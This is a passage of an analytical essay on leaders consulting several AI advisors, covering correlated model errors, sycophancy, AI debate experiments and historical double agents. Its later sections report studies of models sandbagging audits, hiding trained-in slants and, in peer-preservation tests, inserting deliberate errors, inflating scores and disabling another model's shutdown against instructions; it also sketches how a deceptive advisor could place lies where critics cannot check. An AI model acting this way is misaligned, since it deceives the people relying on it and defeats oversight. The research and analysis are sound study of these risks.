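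Models also tend to agree with the user. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites research in which models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 30 decisions and found that chatbots, on average, gave more considerations for the option a user leaned toward than against it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the tendency to the ratings that developers use in training, so switching to another developer's model may not remove it.

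A leader who tells two models which option he prefers pushes both toward the same answer. He can reduce this effect by hiding his preference. In a dispute, he can also start a new conversation and describe the case from his opponent's side. If the model now supports the opponent, its earlier support was very weak evidence that he was right.

### Foreign-policy recommendations

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven showed some bias by country, and they often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain in the same situation. An American president who compared the models' advice might notice that they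 disagreed about escalation but miss their shared bias.

Simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had a similar result. Claude threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64% of its games but never launched an all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose to launch one once, and GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only through accidents built into the game. But all three models were reluctant to concede. A leader who consulted them would hear them disagree about how far to escalate but might hear no case for backing down. Such a gap in advice is one of the malfunctions that Alexander George described.

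Language models can give different answers and still share a leaning, as their votes on United Nations resolutions show. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), four models voted on 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly had adopted. GPT-5 supported nearly all of them, Claude Sonnet often abstained and DeepSeek opposed the most. Yet the three American models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, all voted very differently from the United States. They often endorsed broad humanitarian and arms-control principles in resolutions that Washington had rejected for other reasons. This may be a useful challenge to an American official, but hearing it from all three models is not the same as hearing it from three independent critics.

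Differences between developers' models can also expose a bias. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the same policy with different foreign supporters. Chinese or Russian support lowered Claude Sonnet's rating of a security policy most, and Gemini gave even an economic policy a lower rating because of who supported it. DeepSeek's ratings hardly changed when the researchers asked only for a number. If two models disagree about a policy, removing its supporters' names would show whether the models disagree about the policy itself.

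### Choosing models that differ

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions about world events. Their scale gave 0 points for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination lowered its score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable. The sample is small and the gains are modest.

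Models' past answers are a better guide to how they differ than the names of their developers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models wrote their replies to ordinary requests. It measured similarity with a file-compression program, which can shrink two replies more by compressing them together if they share patterns. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those with the most varied replies gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The method requires no answer key, so a government could use it before having any record of the models' mistakes.

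### From test questions to strategic advice

Among the tasks researchers can score, forecasting is probably the closest to giving strategic advice. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three together were worth 1.18 independent votes. All three tended to overestimate how likely events were.

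Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something happens that nobody could have foreseen. Spiro gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from other research, so the gap between models and people is uncertain.

Many strategic questions cannot be scored for accuracy. Jensen and colleagues point out that foreign-policy decisions often have no objectively correct answer. On such questions, researchers can measure how often models agree, but not how often they agree on a wrong answer.

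Test questions also leave out much of what goes wrong in government. A test usually gives every model the whole problem, while a leader's advisors depend on the reports they receive. Two models that read the same mistaken intelligence report may well make the same mistake, even if their developers trained them very differently. The formulas account for this only if someone measures r on questions that contain the same kind of mistaken information. A correlation measured on honest mistakes also would not apply to models that coordinate to deceive.

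In another respect, the tests may undervalue a second model, because they usually score only the final answer and an advisor also gives reasons. If both models recommend an invasion but only one mentions that the enemy's aircraft might survive the first attack, the leader learns something useful even though the models agree.

Many of the models in these studies are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. If progress cut each model's error rate from 20% to 5% but raised the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.6, false agreement would fall from 8.8% to 3.1%, so a leader could trust the models more when they agree. But the second model would catch only 38% of the first one's mistakes, down from 56%.

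A government could measure the correlation between the two models' errors by recording their forecasts and later checking them against events, much as Team B wanted intelligence estimates to include a review of earlier ones. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 questions. Few leaders make that many major decisions, so their staff would have to use forecasts on smaller questions, such as whether a ceasefire will last the month, and judge how well the result applies to a war.

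## Competing AI advisors and debate between them

A leader can use two AI systems as rival advisors and compare their answers, or have them debate. In a debate, the two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can only ask it questions.

### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

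Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) showed in *Advocates* why two paid advocates can gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. In their model, a decision-maker can keep the current policy or change it in one of two opposite directions, such as raising or cutting the defense budget. Evidence for one change justifies making it, but evidence for both cancels out, and the policy stays the same. The decision-maker can't see how hard an investigator works, so pay depends only on the decision.

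Suppose a search on either side has a 40% chance of finding evidence, and a neutral investigator earns a bonus if the policy changes. Searching one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. Searching both raises the chance by only 8 percentage points, to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because finding evidence on both sides forfeits the bonus. The investigator may therefore skip the second search. A bonus for leaving the policy alone would be worse, since the investigator could earn it by finding nothing.

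Now suppose the decision-maker hires two advocates, one paid if the budget rises and the other if it falls. Each wins 24% of the time by searching (0.4 × 0.6) and never without searching. The same bonus is then three times as strong an incentive to do the second search.

The model fits AI only loosely, because a chatbot doesn't need a bonus to keep searching. But developers reward chatbots during training, and a chatbot rewarded for pleasing users may learn to stop searching once it has a tidy answer.

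### Opposite biases and shared ones

Many advisors care about the decision itself. In *A model of expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. They found that consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. When their biases are opposed, letting the experts rebut each other can bring out everything they know.

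In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for any number of AI advisors. Even if every advisor has the wrong goals, the user can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned advisor, as long as some weighted average of the advisors' interests is close to her own. Suppose a president must choose between a strike and a blockade, and the blockade is better. The table shows how much each option is worth to the president and to two biased advisors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

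| | Strike | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Advisor who favors strikes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Advisor who favors blockades | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two advisors | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Neither advisor shares the president's interests, but their biases cancel out and the average matches exactly. In general, write u(a, y) for the value to the user of action a in situation y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for its value to advisor i. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and situation:

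|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned advisor would have given her, minus 2ε.

The proof is short in the version where the user tries out all the advisors and then picks the one that serves her best:

1. Assume that the developers have reached an equilibrium, so none can gain by changing only its own model.
2. Suppose the user is doing worse than the theorem promises. Any developer could then win her over by making its model behave like a perfectly aligned one.
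3. Since no developer gains from that change, the weighted average of their gains is zero or less.
4. That average is within 2ε of the user's own gain, so she could gain at most 2ε from a perfect advisor, which contradicts step 2.

The guarantee becomes useless when the advisors lean the same way. If the president replaces the advisor who favors blockades with a second one who values a strike at 0.7 and a blockade at 0.4, every weighted average favors the strike, and ε is 0.2. The theorem then guarantees the president at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is no help because even the wrong choice gives 0.5. This is a serious problem for a leader who relies on models from rival companies, because those models share many leanings, such as the tendency not to concede in simulated nuclear crises.

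The theorem also depends on several other assumptions:

- Each developer fixes its model's behavior in advance, and the user knows how each model behaves.
- The user draws correct conclusions from what she hears and acts on them.
- The developers reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute, and do not collude.
- The advisors all have the same information about the world.
- All users have the same interests.

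Real leaders will rarely meet the first two, and competition can't make up for bad intelligence that all the advisors share.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of advisors can come closer to a user's values than any one of them. They gave a language model 100 differently worded sets of instructions and had each version rate ethical dilemmas or movies. The best weighted mix had about 52% less error than the best single version for the dilemmas and 75% less for the movies. A simple average of the movie ratings was worse than the best single version, so a leader's staff can't just average what the advisors say. All 100 versions ran on the same model, so this is weak evidence about rival companies. In another test, using survey answers from nine models, a weighted mix again matched individual people's opinions better than any one model did. But a company's commercial or political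 goals may differ from the opinions its model gives in a survey.

### The debate proposal and its first tests

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie. A judge who couldn't answer the whole question might still settle a dispute about one step. In their first experiments, debaters helped a limited judge classify images by revealing information about them.

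In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in that study answered up to 88% of the questions correctly. When judges heard from a single advisor instead, Khan's team found that a stronger advisor won their agreement more often but made them less accurate, because it was arguing for a wrong answer half the time.

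Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges and added problems in mathematics, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in these tests. When judges could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone.

Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting a text the judge hadn't read. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the judge's lack of access to the text an artificial barrier. The barrier is less artificial for a president, who hasn't read most of the intelligence files. Debate could help such a judge a good deal, as long as someone checks that the quotations are genuine.

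### Debate with human judges

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject people had strong opinions about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics. Each person judged a claim, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. The consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

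In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific topics, such as the safety of mirror life. Each person saw only one debate. The table gives the share of right answers before and after the debate.

| | Debate | Single advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
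| People with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments. In the second, however, the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final score corresponds to 53 right answers from 92 people, which is not clearly better than guessing.

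Debate's advantage over a single advisor also depends on how often that advisor is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, about 84% of people ended with the right answer when the single advisor argued for it, and about 37% when it argued against it. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable advisor, it would have beaten debate by being right more than about 70% of the time.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could consult a chatbot whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They got 73% right and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups would have done better on average by accepting the chatbot's answers. But people who had read both sides did better on the questions the chatbot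 got wrong. Those questions may matter most to a leader if they include whether to go to war.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check an AI's answers with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Afterward, they were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Participants who also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI, did no better, getting 73% right compared with 74% for the rest. A leader's staff could run into the same problem if they start from the advisor's conclusion and try to verify it.

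Using several judges seems to help. When Carro and colleagues weighted judges' votes by confidence, the accuracy of the combined verdict rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further, as groups scored 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterward. A president could therefore have several officials read the same debate and record their verdicts privately before they meet.

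### AI judges

A leader without time to read debates might ask a third AI to judge them. How well this works has so far depended heavily on the model. Carro and colleagues found that access to a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged no better than people (about 70%) until the researchers gave it the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs. Its score then rose to 78.5%.

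Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They had one AI solve coding and logic problems and a second, the critic, say whether it agreed with each solution, while a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and did nothing in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it.

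Five pairs are too few to support a general conclusion, and code is much easier to check than a war plan. But unlike an assigned devil's advocate, this critic was free to agree, so its objections were informative. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, which suggests that a leader could get most of the benefit from one independent critique.

### Persuasive arguments and hidden flaws

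A judge who can't check an argument may reward the better debater. Supporters of debate reply that a skilled opponent will expose a lie, so skill helps the honest side more. In Khan's study, judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, which supports this view. But Carro and colleagues cite a later experiment in which debaters trained in front of a weaker AI judge also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

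Discussion among AI judges did not always favor the right answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in a wrong minority did so only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the pattern reversed, with judges in a correct minority switching 11.1% of the time and those in a wrong minority 27.8%. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to combine models from different developers, but the researchers also gave the mixed judges different personalities, which may account for some of the change.

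A leader who sets one company's model against another's may also mistake the more skilled debater for the one with the stronger case. In both the COVID-19 and the science experiments, the two debaters were the same model, so they were evenly matched. The leader's staff could run the debate twice, with the models swapping sides the second time. If the same answer wins both times, the debaters' skill is less likely to be the reason.

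Long arguments can also hide a flaw. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check five. If the judge picks five at random, there is only a 5% chance that the false step is among them. An honest opponent should point out the false step, but sometimes the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong and can't find the false step either. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

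One proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, has one system break a claim into steps while another estimates how likely each step is to be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the method's guarantees hold only on average and for a weaker kind of equilibrium, and offers a new procedure with worst-case guarantees. Such guarantees require questions that can be divided into steps a person can judge, which may not be possible for a question like "Will their army fight?"

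*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* suggests having the two systems work together, rather than compete, until they either agree or isolate the point they dispute. This leaves the judge much less to read. But cooperation also makes it easier for both systems to settle on the same mistake.

AI judges may reject more good advice when it comes with a long explanation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations. But as the explanations grew more detailed, one model's rejection rate for good recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for the two most advanced models hardly changed. The models could always see the evidence against each bad recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show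 how well they find a flaw that someone has hidden.

### Picking the advisor who agrees

The competition theorem assumes that the user picks the advisor who serves her best. But a leader may prefer the advisor who agrees with him, which gives developers who want his business a reason to compete by making their advisors more flattering. If the leader allowed it, officials could reduce this risk by removing the companies' names from the advice and choosing between advisors based on their past accuracy.

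Debate doesn't remove the problem, because a leader who has made up his mind will always hear one side defend his view. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people who were highly confident in a wrong answer corrected it after 33% of debates and 42% of single-advisor sessions, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate was clearly better at protecting right answers. Highly confident people who started out right abandoned their answer after 13% of debates and 27% of single-advisor sessions. Debate may therefore do more to stop an advisor from talking a leader out of a sound judgment than to change a stubborn leader's mind.

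### Several advisors in practice

Carro and colleagues ran an experiment similar to consulting two companies' chatbots. People read a debate and gave an answer, then discussed it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each of which argued for one of the two answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The messages were limited to 50 words over three turns, and the chatbots argued assigned positions, so the experiment is weak evidence about advisors who give their own views at length.

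Collina and colleagues mention that a user could also ask several models the same question, then show the most promising answer to the others and request critiques. Each model would answer before seeing another model's answer, and the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that one round of critique might be enough.

A leader would still have to choose well among the answers. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Sovrano AI, tested six models on 413 business problems written by experienced professionals. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, giving passing answers to 56.9% of the problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 51.3%. Human experts passed 92.4% of a sample of 33. The test was deliberately hard for AI, because the professionals had to rewrite their problems until a smaller model did poorly.

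If the two leading models failed independently, at least one would have passed about 79% of the time, though shared errors would make the real figure lower. An executive would still have to recognize the better answer, which even specialists found difficult. When two specialists separately ranked the same answers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.34, which means they agreed on which of two answers was better only about two-thirds of the time.

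## Whether a critic can catch an advisor who misleads on purpose

An advisor who misleads on purpose can choose where to lie and what evidence the critic sees, and can prepare answers to likely objections. The advisor may also win over the critic or install a friendly one, as Wei Zhongxian did when he took control of China's censorate.

### Where the lies are

Suppose a critic can check 80% of an advisor's answers against other evidence and catches 60% of the errors among them. The other 20% are hard to check, such as answers about what an enemy leader privately intends, and the critic catches 10% of the errors among those. If the advisor is honest and its errors are spread evenly across all its answers, the critic catches 50% of them (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1). If the advisor lies only on the questions that are hard to check, the critic catches 10% of the lies.

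Lying repeatedly raises the advisor's risk of being caught. The chance that the critic catches at least one of seven such lies is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. A leader can raise that chance by choosing some of the hard questions at random for a full investigation. The last row of the table assumes that staff investigate one hard question in ten and always find the truth.

| | Chance of catching one | Chance of catching at least one of seven |
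|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 50% | 99% |
| Lies only on hard questions | 10% | 52% |
| The same lies, with random investigations | 19% | 77% |

Penalties matter because each lie is so likely to succeed. If the advisor gains 1 from an undetected lie and the critic catches 10% of lies, the penalty must be more than 9 for lying to lose on average. If the critic caught half, a penalty above 1 would be enough. The threat of losing a government contract can deter a company, but it is unclear what would deter a model that acquired its aims by accident in training.

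These figures make the critic look more effective than it is, for two reasons. First, they are calculated as if the critic had a separate chance to catch each of the seven lies, but if all seven rest on one forged document, a critic who accepts the document will probably miss them all. Second, on average, nine lies succeed before the critic catches one. That is too late if the first lie starts a war, though it may be tolerable if the advisor is exaggerating the benefits of a tariff.

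Even a caught lie may look like an honest mistake. If six errors all favor the same policy, chance is an unlikely explanation, because unbiased errors would all point the same way only about 3% of the time. But an honest advisor with a strong bias would produce the same pattern. Whether the advisor is dishonest or biased, the leader has good reason to stop relying on them for that subject.

### Agents who confirmed one another

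During the Second World War, Germany received reports from agents in Britain who were working for the British. The Twenty Committee coordinated their false information from January 1941, according to MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The committee's chairman, the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, wrote in the official account, *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country."

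The most successful of these agents, a Catalan businessman code-named GARBO, convinced the Germans that he had 28 productive sub-agents, whom he and his British case officer had invented. A German officer who compared their reports was comparing the work of the same two men. By the formula for effective votes, 29 sources that always err together count as one.

Agreement among sources is much weaker evidence if there is even a modest chance that one enemy controls them all. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and five sources, each right 80% of the time, all say that it is true. If they are independent, the chance that the claim is true is 99.9%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an enemy controls all five and has them report the opposite of the truth. The chance that the claim is true drops to about 75%. A single source with the same 10% chance of being controlled would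 give 72%, so the other four add very little.

Real deceivers are harder to spot because most of what they report may be true. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, an article in the CIA's journal, explains that an intelligence service often passes accurate "build-up" material first so that the other side will trust what comes later. This is a problem for any leader who chooses advisors by their record. An AI advisor could be accurate on hundreds of small forecasts and still mislead on the one that matters most.

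Begoum also describes how a double agent can gain psychological power over his handler and may even persuade the handler to change sides. The handler is supposed to judge the agent's reliability but may come to like and confide in him.

### Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union

Cuba deceived the CIA for about 25 years. Its intelligence service turned more than four dozen of the CIA's Cuban spies, according to *Castro's Secrets* (Coffey, 2012), a review of a book by Brian Latell, a former American intelligence officer. Latell told MercoPress (2012) that Fidel Castro ran the double agents himself and preferred impressionable teenagers without a university education. When the Cubans learned that a CIA officer was interested in someone in another country, they tried to recruit that person first. The CIA could therefore believe it had found a source on its own when Cuba had already recruited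 that person.

The deception also revealed American plans. In 1963, the CIA sent Desmond FitzGerald, who ran its Cuban operations, to meet a double agent whom it expected to kill Castro. The meeting gave the agent proof that the plot had high-level support. A leader who questions a disloyal advisor can reveal a lot in the same way.

The CIA learned the truth in 1987, when the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected. Cuban television then showed film of CIA officers and their agents at the places where they left messages. Latell relied heavily on defectors, but Cuba's own broadcast supports his main claim. Bicheno, in *Spies of the Caribbean*, thinks the operation far surpassed Britain's wartime deception.

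Double agents also fooled the CIA in East Germany. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* summarizes an article by former CIA chief historian Benjamin Fischer. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s, every CIA agent in the country was working for his side. Fischer was not a neutral witness, since he had once sued the agency, but former CIA director Robert Gates also said double agents had duped it in Cuba and East Germany.

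The Soviet Union's security service, the KGB, showed how a deceiver can prepare for an investigation. By 1987, the CIA wanted to know how Moscow had caught nearly all of the CIA's Soviet agents. The explanation was Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer spying for the KGB. The KGB sent the CIA a false volunteer, Aleksandr Zhomov, who offered to explain the arrests and received an estimated $1 million. Fischer says Moscow sent him to protect Ames.

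Some CIA officers did recognize false sources in these years, but their readers did not learn of it. In 1995, the agency admitted that since 1986 it had issued 35 reports based on double agents and 60 based on sources it suspected Moscow of controlling. False information reached three presidents. The officers responsible for Soviet sources had known or suspected that some were false and circulated the reports anyway. Three former directors said nobody had told them. The CIA argued that the double agents had also supplied some good intelligence, which is probably true because double agents need accurate material to be believed.

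### Angleton and Nosenko

The CIA had also suffered from too much suspicion. James Angleton, its chief of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1975, trusted Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961 and claimed that the KGB had deeply penetrated Western governments. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964, Angleton and two officials in the CIA's Soviet division, David Murphy and Tennent Bagley, suspected that the KGB had sent him to deceive them. The CIA detained Nosenko for more than three years.

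In 1976, five intelligence specialists spent about six months reviewing the case. Their study, which the CIA (2019) released with many passages removed, concludes that Nosenko had been genuine from the beginning. They described his treatment as "outright inhumanity."

The reviewers' most important criticism was that the CIA's Soviet division treated confirmation of what Nosenko said as evidence of deception. Nosenko had suggested that the CIA try to recruit two of his old friends, including Vladimir Suslov, a senior United Nations official in New York. Other sources also indicated that Suslov might be open to an approach. In July 1964, the division wrote that this supported its suspicion that the KGB was offering Suslov as bait. An honest source cannot clear himself if agreement from a second source counts as evidence of a trap.

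The suspicion was harmful because nearly all the CIA's best Soviet sources before 1970 had volunteered. Angleton even alleged that Oleg Penkovsky, one of the most valuable, was spreading disinformation, though Richard Helms and another senior official resisted him. Several senior officers told the reviewers that the theory of a vast Soviet deception had set the agency's work back by years. It also did not help the agency uncover the double agents in Cuba.

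Angleton's job was to protect the CIA from deception, but he and others gained undue influence over its leaders' judgment. He showed his full evidence only to a few followers and preferred to brief people orally, so others could not check his claims. Helms, who became director in 1966, relied mainly on two advisors for his view of Nosenko until 1967, and both gave him incomplete reports and faulty analysis. He eventually asked his deputy, Admiral Rufus Taylor, to investigate, and promptly accepted Taylor's recommendations. A leader who relies on one person to detect deception therefore needs someone else to check that person's work.

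Bagley never accepted that Nosenko was genuine and defended his view in a book that The Washington Times (2007) reviewed favorably. The review also recommends a 1987 article by Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, as one of the best rebuttals of that view. The 1976 reviewers had called the chance of such a Soviet plot negligible. That judgment now seems too strong, since the KGB did send at least one false volunteer, Zhomov, but his mission is not evidence that Nosenko was another.

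### Searching AI models for hidden aims

AI advisors are easier to examine than spies in some ways. An auditor can question a model thousands of times and, with enough access, study its internal activity or retrain it. Researchers test such methods by training a model to hide something and asking other people, or another AI, to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams in a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues detected a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it.

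Auditors did badly in a harder exercise later that year. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave them five models, two of which had learned to hide their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages. The auditors worked in two stages, with more access in the second.

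| What the auditors could do | Working hours | Models judged correctly | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read answers, ask questions and examine internal activity | 160 | 1 of 5 | Missed one deceptive model and accused all three harmless ones |
| Also retrain the models | 80 more | 2 of 5 | Missed the other deceptive model and accused two harmless ones |

After the first stage, the auditors called only one of the five models fit for use, and it was one of the two deceptive ones. It had learned to copy a weaker model's mistakes, so its poor scores looked natural. Measurements of its internal activity pointed to deception, but the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

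Retraining was the most useful method. Training on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities of both deceptive models, though the auditors did not have time to try it on every task. Retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, so better scores did not prove deception. It would also be hard to use on strategic advice, because nobody has a correct answer to a question like "Should we invade?" to train the model on. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such audits fail.

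Sheshadri and colleagues studied something closer to slanted advice. They built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model, made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
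|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and a helper AI that tried many unusual prompts | 51.6% to 58.0%, depending on the type of prompt |
| Conversation and a method of adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The attempt to make models more honest backfired because the models often reported faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. Tools for reading internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the helper AI. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

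One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it through ordinary conversation. On some models, the investigator found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic. A model could mislead one minister and nobody else in the same way. Staff who test it under their own names, with questions the minister would never ask, might see nothing wrong.

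These results may understate what a good audit can do, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is far less capable than the best models of late 2026. But a more capable model might also hide its aims better. All 56 models were hiding something, so the test does not measure how often the investigator would accuse an innocent one. Taylor and colleagues' auditors often made false accusations, and Nosenko's case shows how much harm a false accusation can do.

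Limited access is likely to be a serious problem for governments. An official who uses a commercial chatbot can usually talk to it but cannot retrain it or read its internal activity. A rival company's model acting as the critic has the same limits. The developer has full access but may be responsible for the chatbot's slant.

### Whether models protect one another

An AI asked to criticize another AI may not be neutral. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests of eight leading models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another model but never asked it to protect that model. All eight sometimes did so anyway, against the user's instructions, for example by putting deliberate errors in their answers or disabling the process for shutting the other model down. This happened even when the other model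 had been uncooperative. The highest rate was 99%, though that doesn't mean such behavior is typical.

The most worrying behavior in a critic is score inflation, which means grading another model too generously so that it stays in use. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) lists it among the ways models protect one another. The cause is unclear, but Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggested models may be copying human instincts to protect others or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

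These experiments concerned shutdown rather than advice, so they are weak evidence that models from rival companies would support one another's lies. But if a government tried to deter lying by threatening to replace any model that a critic catches, the critic would have the same reason to protect that model. Staff could reduce this risk by not telling the critic who wrote the advice or what will happen if it finds a lie.

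Staff could test whether a critic favors AI advisors by planting known falsehoods in a set of reports and attributing half the reports to a person and half to an AI. A critic that reported far fewer of the AI's falsehoods would be showing favoritism. Some of the falsehoods should concern questions that are hard to check, because a critic might be honest about obvious errors and lenient about doubtful ones.

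### Would a rival expose the deceiver?

A rival model could remove some of the advantages that Britain and Cuba had. It can read the original intelligence reports instead of the first advisor's summary. Staff can change critics without warning, so a deceiver cannot prepare for any one critic. If a company or its government has built a secret loyalty into a model, a competitor's model is unlikely to share it, so the two may well disagree on subjects where that loyalty affects the advice.

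But anyone can use the leading chatbots, so a company or spy agency that wanted to slant its model's advice could test each false claim on rival models and keep only the ones they accepted. If two models share a blind spot by accident, a deceiver can use it to get lies past the second model without that model's help, much as Hamas exploited a belief that Israel's analysts already shared. An outside enemy could also plant a forged document where both models would read it, and both would then unintentionally mislead the leader.

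Whether a rival catches a deceptive advisor depends mainly on how often the advisor lies and whether independent evidence exists. A rival should eventually expose an advisor that slants its answers on many checkable subjects. It probably won't expose one that waits years and then lies about an enemy's intentions. The rival's opposing advice could still make a leader hesitate, but it would not be a strong warning if the two models often disagree about intentions.

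The best evidence of deception has often come from insiders. Aspillaga exposed Cuba's double agents, and Wolf and his former colleagues described East Germany's. If an AI company deliberately built a slant into its model, an employee could reveal it. If the slant arose by accident in training, employees may not know about it, so it may be worth asking the model directly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often admitted their hidden behaviors when asked, until further training taught them not to.
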